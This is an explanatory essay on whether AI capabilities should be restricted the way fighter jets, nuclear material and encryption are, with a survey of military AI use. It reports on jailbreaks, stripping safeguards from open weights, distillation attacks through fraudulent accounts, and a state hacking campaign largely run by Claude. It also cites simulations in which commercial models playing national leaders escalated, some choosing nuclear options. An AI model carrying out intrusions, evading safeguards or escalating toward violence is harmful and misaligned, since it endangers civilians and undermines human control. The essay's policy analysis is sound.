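# Military AI and the case for restricting access to certain AI capabilities, as advanced weapons are restricted

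## What would it mean to restrict an AI capability?

To restrict an AI capability is to limit who may use artificial intelligence for a particular kind of task, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a virus. Governments already restrict weapons in this way. They decide who may own a working fighter aircraft, for example, whereas software companies normally sell to anyone who pays. In the 2026 Noahpinion essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith notes that an American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. Yet anyone may buy an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks step by step rather than only answering questions), which Smith expects to become more powerful than a gun or a tank. He gives cars as a counterexample, since a driver can kill a crowd with one, but governments still allow their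 sale because the economy depends on them.

The contrast began to matter when commercially available models could do work that had required scarce specialists, some of them employed by states. Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cites a case from late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model with custom software around it. The case rests on the account of the model's developer, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software. In June, the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two newer models and asked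 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back another.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Because newer models are more capable, a rule written for "frontier models" covers different models each year, and it can stop covering an older model whose abilities have not declined.

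During training, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

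A developer can keep a model's weights and let people use the model over the internet (hosted access), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). The security researcher Justin Cappos, interviewed for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it. Some hosts offer an option in between, letting customers retrain a model on their own data without giving them the weights. Most developers that publish weights withhold the training code and data, so open-weight does not mean open source.

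The choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights determines how much control a developer keeps after release. A host can close an account, tighten the rules at short notice or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights. A download site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep using and sharing it. Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, people can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a neglected language.

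A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving certain kinds of help. The developer can train the model to refuse, or add a classifier, a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse and blocks the answer.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, usually through a cleverly written prompt. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them. Users of open-weight models hardly need jailbreaks, because they can alter the weights until the model stops refusing.

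Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which transfers part of the stronger model's capability. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

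### What a restriction can cover

A developer or government can withhold a model's weights, use of the model, or one capability of a model that is otherwise open to everyone.

Every company that offers only hosted access to a model withholds the weights, and the restriction lasts until somebody steals or leaks them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

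Withholding the use of a model means outsiders cannot even send it a question. In June 2026, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-5.6 Sol from all but about 20 customers, each approved by the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, the clearest case of withholding a single capability. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers,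 is the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a third version of the model for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

This restriction affects ordinary customers least. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions never used the weaker model. But it requires software that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic admitted that it had set its classifiers so broadly that, for the time being, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. It also requires keeping the weights from leaking. Anyone who has them can query the model freely and remove its safeguards, so a leak undoes the limits on use and on single capabilities as well.

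### Restricted from whom

Anthropic closed Mythos 5 to the general public, American and foreign alike, and gave access to people who defend important systems. The June 2026 order restricted access by nationality, barring every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

A narrower restriction can target adversary states. Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The distillation campaigns got around this rule through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time.

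None of these restrictions exactly separates dangerous users from harmless ones. A ban on foreigners cuts off a hospital in Lyon but not a criminal in Ohio. A ban on the public stops the criminal if the vetting works, but it also shuts out many people who mean no harm.

A restriction can also apply to a state's own armed forces, and either a supplier or a legislature can try to impose one. Anthropic tried to restrict the US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. According to *AI 161 Part 2*, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", though the Secretary of War could waive the rule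 for up to a year at a time.

### Weapons, and models that armies use

Slotkin's bill covers AI weapons, meaning systems built to fight, such as a drone that selects and strikes a target by itself. It would write Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on such systems, into law.

A general-purpose model is still general-purpose when an army uses it. Anthropic's Claude Gov, for example, is a set of general-purpose models adapted for US national security customers and offered only to them. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reported on them in June 2025. According to the company, the models are designed to handle classified material, contain more knowledge of intelligence and defence, and perform better in languages that matter to those customers.

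Public debate often treats a model and one of its capabilities as the same thing. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", according to the Los Angeles Times. Models of the Mythos class do have strong offensive cyber skills, but they also write ordinary business software and propose hypotheses in molecular biology. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* instead compares AI to electricity. On one view, the output of a large data centre is a raw input that somebody must combine with other materials and processes to make a weapon. How well this comparison holds depends on how much a user has to add to the model before it serves a military purpose, and for some computer security tasks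 that may be rather little.

A ban on an AI weapon leaves the underlying model on sale, while a ban on the model also takes it away from people who use it for other work, such as accountants and programmers.

### One capability, two uses

A capability is dual-use when it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. Finding flaws in software is an everyday example. Suppose a shop builds its login page from freely available code, and a mistake in that code admits anyone who types a certain string of characters in place of a password. A model that reads code well can find the mistake for the shop's engineer, who would fix it, or for a thief, who could use it to break into this shop and any other that uses the same code. The engineer's request and the thief's can be identical word for word.

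OpenAI maintains that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. If this is right, it would improve the balance of good to harm, but the two uses would still overlap, and safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. This happened to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, during an attack in which OpenAI's own agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate, but the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reported, so the company used open-weight models instead.

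### The range of answers

General availability is at the permissive end and means release to any customer, subject only to ordinary terms of use. Open-weight release is even more permissive, because no company then controls users' access to the model.

Delayed release gives everyone the same capability, but later. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages to give people "time to assess the properties of these models". An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Hurel asks in her RUSI commentary whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period that could be negotiated. A delay does little good unless somebody uses the time, for example to fix software before attackers get the same tool.

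A developer can release a capability only to vetted users, and it matters a good deal who vets them. Anthropic has released its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyberdefenders and makers of critical software, and said in June that it would expand access in consultation with the US government. It also planned a trusted-access programme to which security organisations could apply. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the government approved the customers. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives member companies the most advanced models before the public, and suggests that membership may be among the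 most sought-after things in corporate America.

Under state-only use, only government bodies would have a capability. Claude Gov is a state-only product, but Anthropic was selling its other models to the public at the same time, so the agencies got a tailored version of something others could also buy.

The most restrictive option is not to build the capability. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples can be ten times more effective against later malicious retraining than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. This protection can survive publication of the model's weights, unlike a classifier or a list of approved customers. But a general-purpose model also picks up abilities that nobody set out to give it. Anthropic tested its models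 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. It had not explicitly trained them for the task, but it reports that its Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated models built for work on proteins.

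## How are fighter aircraft, nuclear weapons and other advanced technologies restricted?

The United States has never sold another country an F-22 Raptor, the stealth fighter that Air Force leaders long called the most advanced in the world. Congress banned such sales in the defence appropriations act for fiscal year 1998, through a provision known as the Obey amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2009), no money from the act may be used "to approve or license the sale" of the aircraft to any foreign government. Arms sales need official approval, so this funding ban prevents them. Each appropriations act covers a single year, and Congress included the ban in all twelve acts from 1998 to 2009.

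Australia, Israel and Japan expressed interest in the F-22, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, had no objection in principle to selling it to Australia but said he could not do so until the law changed. Japan tried hardest to buy it, reportedly offering about $290 million per aircraft, roughly twice what the US Air Force had been paying, and $300 million towards an export version without the most sensitive technology.

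The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) gives arguments for and against selling the fighter to Japan. A sale would have kept the production line open and let two allied air forces fly the same aircraft. But Japanese military personnel had leaked data on Aegis, an American naval weapon system, in 2002, and a sale would have made it harder to refuse other buyers. China and South Korea were also uneasy about Japanese rearmament. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Support the Development of an Allied Variant of the F-22A* conceded that the export ban may have been prudent in the 1990s but argued that China's growing military strength had since weakened the case for it.

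The United States offered to protect Japan with American F-22s, which it stationed on Okinawa in rotation. Lieutenant General Edward Rice, who commanded US forces in Japan, said of the aircraft, "It's not a capability that Japan must possess." His Japanese counterpart on Okinawa, Lieutenant General Hidetoshi Hirata, doubted that even a permanent American deployment could make up for not owning the F-22, and Japanese officers wanted immediate control of the aircraft in a crisis. Congress had not lifted its ban on F-22 exports when the production line closed. Air Force chief of staff Norton Schwartz had also warned that making the F-22 safe to export would be expensive because it was not designed for export (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*).

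### The F-35, a fighter for chosen buyers

The Pentagon planned from the start to share the F-35 Lightning II, a stealth fighter, with allies. Eight countries joined the programme as partners and paid part of the development cost. Britain paid the most, at $2 billion. Partners that contributed more had more influence over the design and more access to the technology. By December 2024, nineteen governments had agreed to buy the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). The State Department covers exports to the partners with a single standing authorisation, so Congress does not review those sales. Other buyers, such as Japan and Finland, go through the ordinary procedure for arms sales.

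Buyers also face conditions on how they handle the aircraft and what other technology they use. American officials reportedly pressed Switzerland to put up screens beside a runway to stop aviation enthusiasts from photographing the jet. The United Arab Emirates negotiated to buy 50 F-35s for about $23 billion, but President Biden paused the sale over the Emirates' contract with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and the Emirates withdrew from the talks in 2021.

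Turkey was one of the eight partners and was to build engines for the aircraft. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019, after it took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400's radar to study how the F-35 evades detection. Congress then barred any transfer of the jet to Turkey. The executive branch can waive the ban only after certifying that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not get it back, and has bought no other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35 (Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026)). In December 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the system (Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (2026)). The State Department told Newdick that Turkey's eligibility had not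 changed (*Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (2026)).

### From the munitions list to the end-use check

The United States ordinarily controls weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Suppose a European air force wants to buy a fighter aircraft radar from a company in Texas.

The company first checks whether the radar is on the United States Munitions List, which the State Department maintains under the act. The list has 21 categories, from firearms to spacecraft, and includes the technical data needed to build or repair the equipment. If the company is unsure, it can ask the department for a ruling. Any firm that makes listed goods must register with the department, even if it never exports anything.

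Next, the company applies for an export licence, naming the buyer, the final user, any middlemen and the purpose. The State Department can consult the Pentagon and can refuse on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The department has a standing policy of refusing arms exports to some countries, including China and Iran. For the most sensitive equipment, the foreign user signs an agreement not to pass it on without American consent. The company may also need a licence to show the radar's drawings to a foreign engineer at its plant in Texas, since the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country (a "deemed export").

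A foreign government can also buy through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government buys from the manufacturer and sells to the foreign government. Whichever route the buyer takes, Congress must receive notice of large sales before they go ahead. Congress has 30 calendar days to review certain government-to-government sales, according to a notice in the Congressional Record. If the Pentagon later wants to supply more sensitive technology than it first described, it reports the upgrade too, as it did in a Congressional Record notice about a missile sale to Canada. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

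After delivery, American officials check where the equipment went. The State Department checks commercial sales through a programme called Blue Lantern, and the Pentagon checks government sales through one called Golden Sentry. Officials may visit a warehouse to confirm that the buyer exists, or count portable missiles by serial number. A company that breaks the rules can lose its right to export, and its managers can go to prison.

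The seller keeps some power over the buyer even without inspections, because a fighter needs spare parts for decades. The United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency in 2020, and a Turkish official reportedly said in 2025 that the sanctions had held up about $20 billion in parts for Turkey's existing F-16s. Turkey's new fighter, the Kaan, currently flies with American engines, which also need American approval.

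### A second list for dual-use goods

The Commerce Department keeps a separate list for dual-use goods, the Commerce Control List, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The list includes precise machine tools, certain chemicals and advanced electronics, and often defines them by a measurable property, such as how accurately a tool can cut.

A weapon on the munitions list needs a licence for almost any destination. Whether an item on the Commerce list needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. A machine tool might go to Germany without a licence but need one for Pakistan. The Commerce Department also names particular foreign companies and institutions that cannot receive listed goods, and sometimes any American goods, without permission. Most consumer goods need no licence for most countries, but even an item on neither list needs one if the exporter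 knows it will help somebody make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

Since 1996, the United States and other exporting states have coordinated their lists of controlled exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on what to control, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

Neither American list normally restricts sales between Americans. A machine tool that needs a licence for export to Pakistan can be sold to any workshop in Ohio without one. Other laws, such as those on machine guns and explosives, limit who may own a weapon within the United States.

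### Nuclear weapons and the material inside them

The United States controls nuclear weapons at home as well as abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it a crime for a private person to build, own or transfer one. The law is easier to enforce because a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium rather than ordinary materials. These two materials are fissile, meaning that their atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

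Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapon designers prefer about 90%. Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%, and may need thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant to extract it from the spent fuel.

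In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs, fissile material was much harder to obtain than a design. More than four-fifths of the project's roughly $2 billion cost went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. Fissile material became the chokepoint because every bomb needs it and few suppliers control it. The plants that make it are also large and expensive, and they need specialised equipment that exporting states can track.

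The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is an international bargain based on this chokepoint. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they may develop civilian nuclear energy and trade in the technology for it.

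Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United Nations, carry out the checks. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect missing material before a state could turn it into a bomb. The agency uses a working threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could build a weapon.

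Several countries have got around the restrictions on nuclear weapons. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. Iraq signed the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War because they had mostly been checking sites that Iraq declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, though states can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

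Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed lower, since American promises of protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own. States that did want a bomb usually needed years to obtain the material, which gave other governments time to find out and respond.

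### Secret from the moment of writing

American law also tries to control knowledge of how nuclear weapons work. Information normally becomes classified when an official decides it should be. But under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are "restricted data" from the moment they exist, unless the government releases them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government interprets the rule as covering even a design that a private citizen works out alone, without ever seeing a secret document.

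In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, tested the rule when it planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, was a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training. He had pieced the account together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories, and he wanted to show that official secrecy prevented a proper public debate about nuclear weapons.

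The government sued to stop publication. It argued that the article contained restricted data even if all the information came from public sources, because Morland had combined it into something new. The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protects the press from censorship before publication. In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he wrote that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

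The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, its supporters pointed to weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake and left on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, described similar ideas about the bomb in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

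Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and it remains law. The case also exposed a practical weakness in the rule, since an injunction could stop one magazine from publishing but not everyone else who could reach the same conclusions from the same library. Control of fissile material did not have this weakness, because readers of the article still lacked the plutonium needed for a weapon.

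### Encryption, GPS and supercomputers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the Cold War it was mainly a tool of armies and spies, and the United States kept it on its munitions list. By the 1990s, banks and software companies needed it too. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies generally could not export the stronger kinds without a licence.

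The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. In the early 1990s, the US government made it easy to export some mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. Every extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners. In 1995, the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in about eight days, using idle time on his institution's computers.

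Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without licences. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad on the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could lawfully send overseas for others to scan. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, so the American rules drove customers away from American firms but did not stop anyone determined to get the technology.

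In November 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most of the world after a technical review. Some controls remain, including on exports to countries under sanctions. Industry lobbying and the growth of online shopping helped loosen the rules, as did a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, in which courts treated source code as speech.

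The government had much firmer control over the Global Positioning System (GPS), because the US Air Force operated the satellites. From 1990, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers with the right cryptographic keys could remove the errors. During the Gulf War, however, American forces had too few military receivers and relied on many civilian ones, so the Air Force temporarily turned the errors off.

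Engineers found a way to cancel the errors that the US military added to civilian GPS signals under a policy called Selective Availability. A receiver at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard, another part of the government, set up a network to do this for shipping. President Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000, citing the benefits to civilian users and the military's new ability to deny the signal to an enemy in a particular region. The armed forces kept their separate encrypted signals.

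Supercomputers were another Cold War concern because they can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export computers above a performance threshold that depended on the destination and the user. For military buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, the threshold in 1996 was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second.

Ordinary computers soon reached the export threshold. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. Buyers could also link many permitted machines to make a more powerful one. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the threshold five times, to 6,500, 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally 190,000, which was 95 times the 1996 level. Chips improved so quickly that any fixed threshold soon became outdated.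 The Commerce Department adopted a different measure of performance in 2006, and in October 2022 it introduced new thresholds for advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China.

The controls on fighters and fissile material have lasted longest. In both cases, a buyer needs something physical that few suppliers can provide.

| Case | What the government controlled | Chokepoint | Who could lawfully have it | How long the restriction held | What ended it |
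|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 | Sale to any foreign government | A single American production line | US Air Force | From fiscal year 1998 | Production closed with no exports |
| F-35 | Sale, technical data and transfer to others | American approval, parts and support | The United States and approved governments | Throughout the programme | Still in force; Turkey lost access in 2019 |
| Nuclear weapons | Weapons and fissile material | Uranium enrichment and plutonium production | Five recognised states under the treaty | Treaty in force since 1970 | Still in force; four other states have weapons outside it |
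| Nuclear design information | Data on design, manufacture and use | Access to government secrets | People with clearance and a need to know | Since 1946 | Still law; publication elsewhere ended the 1979 injunction after six months |
| Strong encryption | Export of products with long keys | None that lasted, since anyone could copy the code | Anyone in the United States; foreigners mostly under licence | From the Cold War to 2000 | Foreign supply, internet copying and commercial demand |
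| Accurate GPS | Precision of the civilian signal | Satellites under Air Force control | Military users with the keys | 1990 to 2000 | Correction networks, civilian demand and regional denial |
| Supercomputers | Exports above a performance threshold | Few makers at first | Anyone in the United States; foreign buyers depending on country and use | Five threshold rises from 1999 to 2002 | Faster ordinary chips and linked machines outdated each threshold |

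## How do armed forces use AI, and which of these uses are already restricted?

Armed forces use AI to move supplies, read intelligence, plan operations, find targets, guide drones and break into computer networks. The United States Munitions List covers some of this software, such as the software that steers a missile. Other military software runs on general-purpose models that civilians also buy, and a single military system may contain both kinds.

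### Logistics and paperwork

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the American armed forces. During Operation Epic Fury, the American attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor and asked them for working prototypes within 24 hours. They built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool picked out State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. Another summarized the past day's records of aircraft movements and cargo in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken staff four to five hours. The commander still decided what to send where. All these figures come from one official, and nobody has confirmed them independently.

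The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores military supplies, reports more than 200 uses of AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. The Pentagon is also starting a pilot in which AI helps manage classified information, Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

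It is unclear which of these tools a ban on selling "military AI" would cover, since an airline or a supermarket chain might buy much the same software. RUSI nevertheless warns against dismissing the tools as office automation, because they also affect how an army fights.

### Intelligence analysis

Drones and satellites collect far more images than analysts can study. In 2022, an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to screen images before analysts review them. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor.

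*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that came out of this work. Computer-vision models search drone video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The platform shows these on a map alongside data from radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Analysts still review the labels the models assign.

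The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Maven uses vision models to find objects and large language models to work with text. With the language models, which Anthropic supplied until at least spring 2026, an analyst can ask a question in ordinary English or look for patterns across thousands of sightings. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again, but nobody outside the government can check these figures.

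### Planning

Maven uses the position, fuel and travel time of nearby aircraft and missiles to rank the options for striking each target. An officer chooses one and gives the order. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven did the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS cites this comparison as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but the exercises, unlike the invasion, involved no enemy fire.

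In the Iran war, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post account summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Guardian reported that the system also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The Post relied on three unnamed people, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), so it is difficult to say which of these tasks the language model performed. American forces also reportedly used Claude, through another Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

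Some experiments suggest what might happen if commanders let AI make larger decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how Rivera and colleagues had five commercial models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the scenarios were invented. Nobody has reported an army using a model in this way. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a political statement rather than a treaty, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

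### Target identification

Israel was using AI to generate targets before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff, said that one system produced 100 targets a day during fighting in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of another system, Lavender, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population to score how likely each person was to be a militant. Early in the war, it flagged up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had to approve each strike. But one said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man, even though a sample check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify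 militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. These figures indicate how fast targeting was, but not how many targets AI found or how many were correct. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight unclear.

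One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be to blame. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note because military systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report covered in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor published its findings.

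RUSI attributes the Minab strike to human rather than machine error. If the press accounts are right, human approval did little good because the file was wrong. A better-connected system might have shown staff the analyst's note, but a system that produces targets faster leaves them less time to check each one.

### Drones over Ukraine

Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. In 2025 it carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes, a third of them against Russian personnel. These figures are collected in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), and several come from Ukrainian officials.

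A human pilot steers most of these drones by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often breaks the connection in the last few hundred metres, so some drones carry a small computer with a vision model. The pilot marks a target, and the model keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

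Diplomats use "autonomous weapon" to mean one that selects and attacks targets itself once somebody has activated it, so the operator may not know what it will hit, or when. A drone that loses its signal after a pilot has picked the target does not meet this definition. Autonomous weapons need not use AI, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). For example, automatic guns have protected warships from missiles since the 1980s. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armed drones have chosen their own targets in a few conflicts, but there has been no widespread rollout. The Red Cross is more alarmed, and ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as already in use and spreading fast. Outsiders usually cannot tell from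 a video of a strike whether a person chose the target.

### Offensive cyber operations

The best-documented case of a state using AI to attack computer networks is the Chinese operation of 2025 against about thirty targets. The operators gave Claude a target and a set of ordinary hacking tools. The model mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

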